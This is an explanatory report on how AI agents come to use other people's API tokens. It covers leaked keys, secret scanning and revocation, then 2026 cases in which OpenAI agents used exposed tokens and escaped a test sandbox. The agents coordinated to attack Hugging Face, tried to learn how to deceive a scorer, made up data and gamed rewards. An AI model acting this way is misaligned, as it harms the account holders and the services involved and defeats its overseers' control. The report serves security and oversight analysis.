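The simplest way for an agent to get a person's token is for that person to provide it. Agents also find tokens in published code, web pages and files on the computer they run on, or receive them from other agents or thieves. Secret scanning, an automated search for leaked credentials, can close some of these routes, but only if the token is public and someone then cancels it.

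### Agents run on their users' own keys

People who set up an agent on their own computer usually want it to reach a mailbox, a code host or a search service. They create an API key and put it where the agent's software can read it, often in a configuration file or an environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to programs).

OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* tells developers that a key is "intended to be used by you" and that sharing it breaks the terms of use. It also recommends keeping the key in an environment variable, where any program the developer starts may be able to read it. If another company runs the agent, the key leaves the user's computer. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* warns that people who upload a key to an outside tool give the tool's developer access to their account.

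Users also put keys in the configuration files of MCP, the system that connects AI models to tools. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 24,008 unique secrets (credentials that have to stay private) in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 worked when the company tested them. GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked secrets, so it has an interest in large numbers. It blames the leaks partly on setup guides for popular MCP servers, which show users how to write the key straight into the file, where it becomes public if they later publish the project.

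GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces of OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that became popular in January 2026. One was a token that gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation.

### What an agent can read on its computer

A user who means to give an agent one credential may also give it access to others. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) studies skills, which are add-on packages of written instructions and scripts for agents. Many agent systems run skills directly on the user's machine, where a skill can read credentials in environment variables and configuration files without the user approving each one.

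In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through npm packages and stole secrets from the computers that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 unique secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid. Each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. But 59% of the machines were automated build systems, so these figures don't describe a typical laptop.

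Agents can also come across the same files by accident, without an attacker. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the computer's variables instead and leaked live passwords.

### Public code

Programmers sometimes write a key into a program to get it working, then publish the program with the key still inside. GitGuardian scans public commits (saved sets of code changes) on GitHub and counted 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Its software looks for the formats of particular issuers' keys and uses machine learning to classify strings without a fixed format, such as passwords. The total includes secrets that no longer work or that GitGuardian cannot test. Public commits grew by 43% that year, so the rise in secrets may reflect the greater volume of code.

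GitGuardian also retests secrets it found in earlier years. Of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. In its headline, the company describes the 2026 figure as 64% of all secrets leaked in 2022, but the sample excludes those its software could not confirm as valid at the time.

AI coding tools write some of the code that leaks secrets. GitGuardian found a secret in 3.2% of commits that name Anthropic's Claude Code as a co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits in 2025. The Claude Code commits made up 0.4% of the commits it scanned and 0.9% of the leaks. Their monthly rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 in December, about the same as for human programmers. The yearly average of 3.2% is higher than even the August peak, so the yearly and monthly figures must have been measured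 somewhat differently, and the size of the gap is uncertain. The method also misses AI-written code that has no co-author label.

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It also found that 28% of the incidents it recorded inside companies involved secrets exposed only outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys while fixing urgent problems. An agent that can search a company's chat history can also read the keys pasted there.

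### Web pages and datasets

A website can expose a key that its developers kept out of their published code. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) analysed a September 2025 crawl of about 10 million websites, which recorded everything a browser loads with each page. They found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Stripe and OpenAI. The keys had been public for 12 months on average. The true number is higher, because the researchers tested keys for only those 14 services.

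About 84% of the exposures were in JavaScript, the code that a page sends to the visitor's browser. Several site owners said they had stored their keys in environment variables, as security guides advise, but the tool that packaged the site for release had replaced the variable names with the keys. A scan of the original source code would not find these keys.

Security researcher Silas Cutler started KeyDrop to find exposed keys across the internet and report them to the companies that issued them. By September 2025 it had recorded 4,700 sightings of only 103 different OpenAI keys, according to Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*. That is about 46 sightings per key, so counting sightings can greatly exaggerate the number of keys at risk. Demir and colleagues confirmed 181 working OpenAI keys in that month's crawl alone, so KeyDrop's list was incomplete.

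Web archives copy these pages, including the keys, and AI developers train models on the archives. Demir and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the scanning company Truffle Security on 12,000 live keys and passwords in training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek. They think the report's method probably overstated the danger, because it did not separate secret keys from those that are safe to publish.

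A key that was safe to publish can also become dangerous later. For years, Google told developers that they could put certain API keys in web pages to identify their projects to services such as Google Maps. If someone on the project later enabled Gemini, Google's AI service, the same key could also give access to Gemini and the files stored there. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, by Leon of Truffle Security, reports 2,863 live keys with this problem in the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. Gemini has rejected unrestricted keys since 19 June 2026, and Google planned to stop accepting the older type of key there entirely by September, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026).

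### Tokens that pass between agents

Programmers often make a script print its internal values when debugging. When a person runs the script, a printed token appears on their own screen. Agent software feeds printed output back to the model, which can then repeat the token in a reply or a message.

Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 skills from SkillsMP, a large skill marketplace, as it stood on 12 February 2026. They searched the sample for suspicious code and instructions, then ran 3,156 candidates in isolation with fake credentials to see where these went. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. They attributed 437 of these to carelessness, and printed output accounted for 73.5% of the faults in that group. The other 83 were malicious, including one that advertised weather forecasts while its code sent the user's credential file to an attacker.

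Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed tokens on a much larger scale. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz told its maintainer that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. Nobody had switched on the rules that restrict access to each table. The founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database held API tokens for 1.5 million agents, registered by about 17,000 human owners. Anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. The maintainer closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz made contact. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same fault.

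Moltbook's own tokens gave access only to Moltbook accounts. But the database also contained 4,060 private conversations between agents, in some of which they had shared working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text. Anyone who copied one of these keys could have run up charges on its owner's OpenAI account, even though OpenAI had no part in Moltbook's mistake.

Moltbook also could not tell whether a post under an agent's name came from an AI model or from a person using a script, which is the reverse of the calendar service's problem.

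Agents can also share tokens deliberately. Business Standard (2026) reported that during the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, one agent posted exposed credentials to a message board for other agents to try.

### Vendors that hold tokens for many customers

Products that connect to a customer's other accounts usually store the customer's tokens. A break-in at the vendor can expose the tokens of hundreds of organisations, as happened in the 2025 theft from Salesloft's Drift chat product. This can happen even if the account holders followed every rule about keeping keys private.

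Companies that host tools for agents now hold their customers' API keys. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery.ai, a popular registry that also hosts MCP servers, and reported it to the company. The flaw exposed a token with far too many permissions, which gave control of more than 3,000 hosted servers and access to the API keys of thousands of customers.

Consultants also hold customers' credentials. In October 2025 a criminal group copied 570 gigabytes of data from an internal code server of Red Hat's consulting business. The files included customer project reports that contained API keys and tokens, and the theft affected about 800 organisations.

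### Secret scanning, step by step

GitHub scans public code for other companies' tokens and alerts the companies that issued them. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* and GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners* describe the process:

1. The issuer gives GitHub a pattern that matches its tokens. A distinctive prefix helps, as does a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest of the token that let software discard lookalikes.
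2. GitHub searches public repositories, npm packages and discussion pages for strings that fit the pattern. If a credential has two parts, GitHub raises an alert only when both are in the same file.
3. GitHub sends the issuer each match and, usually, the address where it found it.
4. The issuer checks whether the string is a real token that still works.
5. The issuer decides whether to revoke the token, replace it or contact the owner.

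If Dana published her calendar token, the calendar service might receive this message, with invented details:

```
[{
  "token": "calx_demo_7Qm2vT9EXAMPLE",
  "type": "calendar_api_token",
  "url": "https://code.example/dana/scripts/sync.py",
  "source": "commit"
}]
```

The validity check in step 4 matters because many strings look like tokens. Demir and colleagues found about 2 million matches on web pages and confirmed only 1,748. About 1.9 million came from a loose pattern for GitHub tokens, which also matched tracking codes and other harmless identifiers.

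Since February 2024, GitHub has also blocked uploads to public repositories by default when it recognises a secret in them, according to its *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024). Contributors can override the block.

Issuers respond to an exposed token in different ways:

- Anthropic deactivates the key automatically and emails the user.
- OpenAI, Adobe and RubyGems disable keys automatically under an arrangement that GitHub (2021) announced, with the whole process taking a few seconds.
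- The payments company Paddle revokes keys automatically, according to Paddle's *Automatic detection and disabling of exposed API keys* (2025).
- Google Cloud has disabled exposed service account keys by default since June 2024, but customers can opt out.
- The code host GitLab revokes its own personal access tokens at once. For AWS, Google Cloud and Postman keys it only notifies the issuer, and GitLab's *Automatic response to leaked secrets* limits the service to public projects on its most expensive plan.
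- AWS blocks some of the actions that a thief might take and alerts the customer, but leaves the key partly working.
- Cloudsmith, which hosts software packages, notifies the owner and leaves revocation to them.

### Why exposed tokens stay alive

AWS stops short of disabling keys because that could break its customers' live systems. Account holders have the same worry, since revoking a shared key stops every program that uses it. GitGuardian thinks many teams choose to do nothing because that is least likely to break anything.

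Other owners delete the visible copy without revoking the key. Demir and colleagues emailed the affected organisations and then checked the keys daily. After two weeks, the number of exposed keys had halved, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After almost six months, 660 still worked. Deleting a key from a page does not remove it from archived copies, and deleting one from a code repository does not remove it from forks, which are independent copies that other people maintain. Chen and colleagues found that after the owners of 107 repositories had removed leaked credentials, the credentials survived in more than 50 forks.

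Some owners believed their keys were harmless. One firmware developer told Demir and colleagues that an exposed GitHub token could only read public code, then checked and found it had full access. Another owner had disguised keys so that scanners would not flag them.

Many tokens never reach an issuer's revocation system. Consumer Reports found that Google, OpenAI and Stripe were working with KeyDrop on automated reports, while Amazon, Microsoft, GitLab and PayPal required researchers to report by email or web portal. Passwords and custom tokens that have no fixed format are also hard to scan for. GitGuardian had 1.3 million secrets it could not test and rated 17,000 of them critical.

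An expiry date would disable an exposed token even if nobody noticed the leak. OpenAI strongly recommends setting one for new keys and lets administrators enforce a maximum lifetime, but many API keys from other providers never expire. Expiry also limits how long an agent can use a key that its user shared privately, which scans for publicly exposed keys would not find.

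## Cases of automated callers using other people's tokens

Investigators have described several cases from 2025 and 2026 in which automated callers used other people's tokens. OpenAI's agents found exposed tokens on the public internet and used them on Hugging Face, a US crime-statistics service and elsewhere, although nobody had told them to. In the Salesloft Drift theft, people stole the tokens and wrote scripts to use them. The same questions apply to each case: whose token it was, where it was, what the caller did with it, what was visible to the service, who noticed, and how long it took to find the operator.

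### Exposed Hugging Face tokens in May 2026

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, computer environments meant to limit what a program can reach. Some sandboxes had no internet access, and others could read the web through a gateway that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a training run on 13 May in which an agent with web access needed a file from a protein database. The agent searched for the file's name and for a fingerprint computed from its contents, and also looked in published source code, but did not find the file. It reasoned that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face, so it searched there, using a Hugging Face user's token that was already exposed on the internet.

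On 26 May, agents in another run found six exposed tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. This time they also wrote to the site. OpenAI's timeline, in UTC, covers about an hour:

- At 20:04, an agent saved a file in a repository associated with a particular user's account. This is the earliest confirmed case of OpenAI's agents writing a file to an outside platform.
- At 20:15, a request with the same token asked Hugging Face to create a private dataset.
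- At 20:49, agents set up a small relay program in a Space, Hugging Face's feature for hosting apps.
- At 20:54, they sent a Google search through the relay, looking for a file they had failed to download.
- At 21:08, they used a second person's account to set up another relay, and sent that request through the first one.

Hugging Face received valid tokens with permission for these actions, so the new dataset and relays would have looked like the account holders' own work. The relay also weakened one of the few other clues, the caller's network address. A website receives the relay's address instead, so Google would have seen a search coming from Hugging Face's servers.

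Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching parts of the internet that were off limits. OpenAI published its detailed account of the tokens on 26 August, three months after the activity of 26 May. The company found no evidence connecting that activity to the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

### Fourteen tokens and a message board

The July intrusion began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave notes for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages. Over the following days, agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to get out of the sandbox and into Hugging Face's internal systems.

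On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. It checked that the accounts could write to the site and posted the tokens on the message board for other agents to use. Hugging Face had issued the tokens and also hosted the dataset, so it could in principle have found them without an outside report.

The message board made each discovery much more useful. An agent that joined late didn't have to look for a token, because others had already collected and tested them. Roughly 1,200 agents were on the main board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two staff members of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, wrote with a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 agents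 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also used credentials for other services. OpenAI later counted four platforms besides Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One was a company OpenAI calls Organization 1, which stores software packages. At 18:14 on 9 July, an agent found a customer's credentials for it in an archive of publicly posted text. Forty-five minutes later, agents made their first upload to the customer's account. They used the account until 13 July to store API responses, attack files and more credentials. OpenAI found no effect on Organization 1 beyond the use of that account.

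The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a relay. They used exposed credentials in some of the requests they sent through it to other companies' APIs. Callers didn't need a credential to use the application, and Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

### How matching credentials connected two investigations

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system that carried out many thousands of actions. The company did not yet know which model the system used, and suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a downloadable model without restrictions. The main model turned out to be an unreleased one that OpenAI was testing.

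Hugging Face could tell mainly from the caller's behaviour that it was automated, but could not tell which agents were calling or who was responsible for them. It cancelled and replaced the affected credentials, advised users to replace their tokens as a precaution, and informed law enforcement.

OpenAI was slow to suspect itself. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool warned of unusual API calls involving identities on OpenAI's own package server. The people who investigated had no reason at first to connect this warning with Hugging Face. They made the connection on 20 July, in these steps:

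1. OpenAI traced the activity on its server to the storage account at Organization 1.
2. Among the files preserved from that account, it found Hugging Face credentials.
3. It told Hugging Face, so that Hugging Face could replace them.
4. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion.
5. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the same Organization 1 account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

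Two unrelated attackers are unlikely to hold the same long random strings by chance, so a match is strong evidence that the investigations had a common source. That source could still have been a shared leak, but the account and server name made this much less likely. In this case the credentials gave two companies something to compare, as an agent identifier would have. This worked only because the agents had kept copies where OpenAI could examine them, and because OpenAI was willing to ask.

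On 21 July, 11 days after the agent found the 14 tokens, OpenAI announced that it was responsible. It could have stopped the agents sooner. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the server failed, responders found that somebody had taken control of it. They closed the routes they knew about, and security tests resumed on 7 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

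Agents can also use credentials that earlier agents left behind. On 19 July, the day of the alert, a different internal model came across signing-key material from the earlier activity and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Other people's keys for FBI crime statistics

The FBI publishes crime statistics through an API that requires a key. Anyone with an email address can get one from api.data.gov by filling out a short form. Agents apparently built by OpenAI used keys issued to other people instead.

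Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found the traces. He told Nolan that the agents had searched the open web for exposed keys, and that one of the keys was on an obscure GitHub code-sharing page. Another trace was on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. Agents had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times, which recorded their FBI queries and one user's key in a public log.

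The Vanderbilt log shows why people are advised to keep tokens out of web addresses, which servers record. It also shows that an agent that finds an exposed token can expose it again. Even if the owner had deleted the key from her own page that week, it would still have been readable at Vanderbilt.

An agent may look for someone else's key, even when keys are free, because it cannot sign up for its own. *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, a Reuters story by Satter and Seetharaman from 9 September 2026, reports that the researchers who first identified the activity thought OpenAI had given the agents demanding research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post anything. An agent under that restriction could not normally submit a sign-up form or pass its CAPTCHA. But it could read a page with somebody's key on it and then include the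 key in a request for data, which also counts as reading.

The FBI's API would have received valid keys and responded under its usual limits. The outside researchers who exposed the case had to work from traces on other websites. DeGraff's findings followed a report by the Nightingale Collective about a dormant German wiki for software developers, where agents had left roughly 17,000 posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says that OpenAI acknowledged this "wiki incident" the day after the report and admitted it had not disclosed the incident.

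According to Satter and Seetharaman, investigators tied other sites to the same group of agents by looking for similar usernames, strings of text from the German wiki that appeared elsewhere at about the same time, and work on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Some of the activity came from network addresses at Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses but many other companies also rent. No single clue would have been enough, but together they make a good case that the agents were OpenAI's. This evidence is less direct than the matching credentials in July. Most of the activity dated from May to July, so outsiders took about two months or more to attribute it.

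The researchers told Nolan that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database but had "only" got around restrictions on bots, and that almost anyone could have acquired the keys. Later findings support the claim that no private database was hacked. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the forensics firm Asymmetric Security listed the FBI's crime data site among 55 from which the agents had taken data, and that most of this data was public. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines records from two web services that agents had used to send requests. It reports two crude, unsuccessful attempts to hack government sites other than the FBI's, but no case in which agents obtained information that wasn't already public.

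The agents used the key holders' hourly allowances, and the key holders would have received any complaint about the traffic, so the word "only" fits the FBI's data better than it fits the key holders.

### Leaked keys in OpenAI's September disclosure

A week after Nolan's article, OpenAI published reports on six further incidents and a procedure for disclosing such cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe one in which a model that had to find a company's earnings data searched public GitHub repositories for exposed API keys and tried to use disposable email addresses. When it still could not retrieve the figures, it made them up. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, reports that this happened in training.

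The disposable addresses suggest that the model was trying both to get somebody else's credential and to sign up for its own under a throwaway identity. Signing up would have looked to a service like the arrival of a new customer.

OpenAI found this case in its own records, where it can read the model's reasoning as well as its requests. A service that receives a leaked key can't see that reasoning, and the key's owner sees even less, so both depend on the operator to tell them. Under the new procedure, OpenAI says it will publish straightforward incidents within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer. Using someone else's token always involves at least two third parties, the account holder and the receiving service, so the people with the most reason to want a quick warning may have to wait longer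 for it.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, before any of these incidents became public, thieves used scripts and stolen tokens to copy data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores businesses' customer records. The tokens belonged to customers of Salesloft, whose Drift chatbot runs on companies' websites and sends the details of promising visitors to Salesforce. Drift needs an OAuth token from each customer to do this, and Salesloft stores those tokens.

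Krebs on Security's *A Little Sunshine*, a news column on computer crime, reported on 1 September 2025 that the theft extended beyond Salesforce. Google had warned that the thieves also took valid tokens for hundreds of other online services that customers can connect to Salesloft, including Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon's file storage, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Companies were hurrying to cancel the tokens before anyone could use them. Secret scanning would not have found these tokens because they had never been public.

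Salesforce was in some ways better placed than the services in the other cases, because calls made with these tokens were traceable to Drift rather than to an employee. This helps a company find the source of a theft and cut off one application without locking out its staff. But Salesforce could not recognise the thieves from the token alone. Drift was an automated caller with permission to read customer records, so automated calls using its token were to be expected.

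People chose the target here, and ordinary scripts could do the copying, so no AI agent had to decide anything. The mechanism was still the same as in the agents' cases. The harm a borrowed token does depends first on what it gives access to. This data was private, so the loss was greater than any the agents caused with an exposed token alone.

### What the tokens did without a software flaw

In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents used valid tokens as any holder could, and they also exploited software flaws. Accounts of the intrusion often conflate these two methods, but neither cancelling tokens nor fixing the software would prevent both.

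| What the caller did | Credential | Did it need a flaw in the receiving service? |
|---|---|---|
| Searched Hugging Face for a file, 13 May | An exposed user token | No |
| Created a dataset and relays on Hugging Face, 26 May | Exposed user tokens | No |
| Stored files at Organization 1, 9–13 July | A customer's exposed credentials | No, although agents had used flaws elsewhere to get online |
| Ran programs on Hugging Face's internal servers, 11–13 July | Exposed user tokens, then Hugging Face's own credentials | Yes |
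| Fetched FBI crime statistics | Exposed API keys | No |
| Copied companies' Salesforce data, August 2025 | OAuth tokens stolen from Salesloft | No, although the thieves first had to get the tokens from Salesloft |

The one row marked "Yes" covers the most serious harm to Hugging Face. With the help of software flaws, the agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read a limited amount of internal data. The 14 user tokens alone would not have been enough for this, but they gave the agents accounts that could upload to the site. An outsider would otherwise have had to register for such an account.

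Once the agents were inside, though, they collected Hugging Face's own credentials. The first appeared on the message board on 11 July, 26 minutes after an agent had obtained internal data through a flaw. Another agent later took a credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. It did not need to attack Hugging Face's software, because others already had. A flaw that one agent exploits can therefore supply tokens to hundreds of agents that exploit nothing, and the tokens keep working after the company fixes the flaw, until somebody cancels them.

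Agents can also cause harm without a token. Archived code suggests that OpenAI's agent needed no credential in the June 2026 breach of an Australian Medicare data portal.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI says that its agents were trying to complete their tasks and that nobody intended the intrusion. It blames what it calls a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model has solved, some of which may have no solution. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join in the longer OpenAI allowed them to work.

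OpenAI also accepts that its training may have taught the models some of this behavior. Training rewards models for successful results, and some had earned rewards by cheating. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and received full credit. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that models had explored and exploited their surroundings more often as one training run went on.

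The last part of OpenAI's explanation is that the agents in the test lacked two safeguards. Its customers' agents run with instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model can review risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, cut attempts to break into other systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs where OpenAI tried it.

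This last point is encouraging about OpenAI's products but less encouraging for the services that receive the tokens, because the safeguards are on the operator's side and a service cannot tell from a request whether the operator has switched them on.

The security test is also an incomplete explanation. An agent told to break into software may treat a leaked token as part of the exercise, but the agent of 13 May was looking for a protein file, the model that searched GitHub for keys was looking for earnings data, and the agents that used the FBI keys were apparently answering research questions. As in ExploitGym, these agents could not get what they needed for their tasks by the permitted route. On this evidence, a missing file or a blocked download can be enough to make an agent look for somebody else's credential.

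### METR's different account of the motive

METR and its Redwood colleague agree that impossible tasks drove many agents to the message board, but they disagree with OpenAI's simpler account, in which the agents were looking for solutions online. METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked.

To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string as proof that it had broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the right string for any task. They didn't rely on this because they believed the scorer would also read their records and reject a string obtained by the wrong method, so they wanted to know what the scorer checked and how to deceive it. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never built that check, and the agents could have passed by submitting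 the strings they had.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that this was "a much more elaborate and intense type of cheating" than stealing an answer key (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). If agents search only for answers, a company can protect its tokens and data by keeping the answers off the internet. But agents trying to find out how they are judged may look anywhere that seems likely to hold a clue, including the accounts of people unconnected to the test.

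METR had unusually good access, but its findings have limits. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so their conclusion about motive does not cover the tokens used in May. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. One of these agents had taken part in the hack, according to Axios. Cotra said the researchers did not believe it had deceived them but could not confirm this.

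### Whether the agents misunderstood their instructions

The agents' messages suggest that some doubted they were allowed to use other people's tokens, so clearer instructions might not solve much of the problem. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes an agent that described attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". The agent then wrote, "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." METR also found agents that joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task.

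*The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues from this kind of evidence that the models were not simply following orders. It cites an earlier METR example in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of credit for API calls and found free computing power online, although it recognised that this broke the rules of its task. The essay also mentions a less clear case, in which a test's public instructions conflicted with what OpenAI had told the model. Some breaches may therefore come from confusion, but an agent that writes "arguably unauthorized" and continues has at least noticed that it may not have permission.

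Another LessWrong essay, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, accepts much of OpenAI's account but criticises its conclusions. OpenAI describes monitoring and added instructions as ways of reducing misalignment, meaning the models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. The essay raises the concern that this confuses treating the symptoms with removing the cause. A monitor that blocks a call made with a stolen token prevents immediate harm, but the model may still be inclined to try again where nobody is monitoring it.

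Fried and Sabin report that many security experts see a more ordinary failure and think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that both sides had a point, because the models had improved faster than the company expected and its controls had been insufficient. Cotra considers relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months.

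For exposed tokens, the security experts have the stronger case. Better agents will presumably discover more new software flaws, but they can't make a cancelled token valid again. If the owners or Hugging Face had cancelled the 14 tokens before 10 July, the agent that found them could not have used them, whatever its motive. It might then have looked for other tokens, and scans of public code and web pages show that there were plenty to find.

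## Why the problem grows with the number of agents

Even if each agent very rarely uses a stranger's token, it will happen often once enough agents are running. People are exposing more tokens, as GitGuardian's yearly counts show, and thieves' software can try a key within seconds of taking it. More agents are also searching the web and reading files, so more of them may come across an exposed token. Agents can then pass tokens to each other, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board.

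### The chance that at least one run uses a token

A run is one agent working on one task. Let r be the chance that a single run finds and uses a particular exposed token. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − r. If n runs behave independently, the chance that none of them uses the token is (1 − r)^n, so the chance P that at least one does is:

```
P = 1 − (1 − r)^n
```

Suppose r is 1 in 100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration:

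| Number of runs (n) | Chance that at least one uses the token | Average number of uses (n × r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

An operator who checked 1,000 runs would probably see nothing wrong and might conclude that its agents don't use other people's tokens. Over a million runs, the same agents would almost certainly do so at least once.

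If n rises a hundredfold, r must fall to about a hundredth of its old value to keep P the same. In this example, r would have to fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. A new model that halved r would offset only a doubling of n.

The formula covers one token. If m similar tokens are exposed, the average number of uses is m × n × r, so ten times as many tokens and ten times as many runs produce a hundred times as many uses.

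r is the chance that a run finds the token while it still works, multiplied by the chance that the run then uses it. Cancelling tokens sooner lowers the first chance, and training agents not to use them lowers the second. Cutting each chance tenfold would offset a hundredfold rise in n, but agents that search more thoroughly raise the first chance again.

### Runs of the same model are not independent

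Runs of one model share the same training and often the same instructions, so they tend to go wrong together. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a flaw that raises r from zero to 1 in 10,000. The average r is still 1 in 100,000. But with 100,000 runs, the chance that at least one uses the token is about 10%, compared with 63% in the table. If the flaw is present, about ten runs use the token. The simple formula can therefore overstate how often anything goes wrong and understate how many runs are involved when it does.

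Communication between agents makes this worse. METR counted 533 agents active on OpenAI's message board while the attack on Hugging Face was under way, and over 90% of them quickly joined in.

Training may weaken this effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, describes a test with a simulated message board containing improper instructions, such as requests to approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that took part in the July intrusion, followed the instructions in 52% of samples. Astra looked at the board in some samples but never followed the instructions. OpenAI designed the test to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's rate in ordinary work is presumably much lower.

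### How soon someone uses an exposed key

An exposed token causes harm only if someone uses it before it is cancelled. To time the first use, researchers leave decoy keys where thieves will look, and each key triggers an alert when someone tries it. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) calls this "its own genre" of security research and lists examples going back to 2020. The callers the researchers identified were mostly ordinary scripts, so the results show how quickly leaked keys were already being used without AI agents.

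*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the security blogger hrbrmstr, describes decoy AWS keys left on web servers, in files where programmers often store credentials. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of keys and, ten seconds later, tried to use them to run Amazon's cheapest text-generating AI model. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels also tried to use keys ten seconds after taking them. Both machines were running the same script, which was not an AI agent. The decoys' settings blocked every request to run a model.

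The keys were first used ten seconds after they were stolen, but they may have been on the server for much longer. According to an article on longform.social, in six cases from May 2026 involving AWS keys exposed on AI infrastructure, 30 to 105 seconds passed between the theft and a check that the key worked. Attempts to abuse the keys continued for at least 17 hours after the exposed system had been shut down.

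Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) measured time from the moment a key became public. The test put working AWS keys in 75 private code repositories, then made them public for five different durations, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories for each. The first contact came after six minutes. The tester, who posts on the forum Lemmy as peternovakdev, says most first contacts came at around eight minutes and suspects a delay before newly public repositories show up. One caller was running TruffleHog, a program that searches for secrets. The busiest caller only asked AWS which account each key belonged to, which is an easy way to check that a key works.

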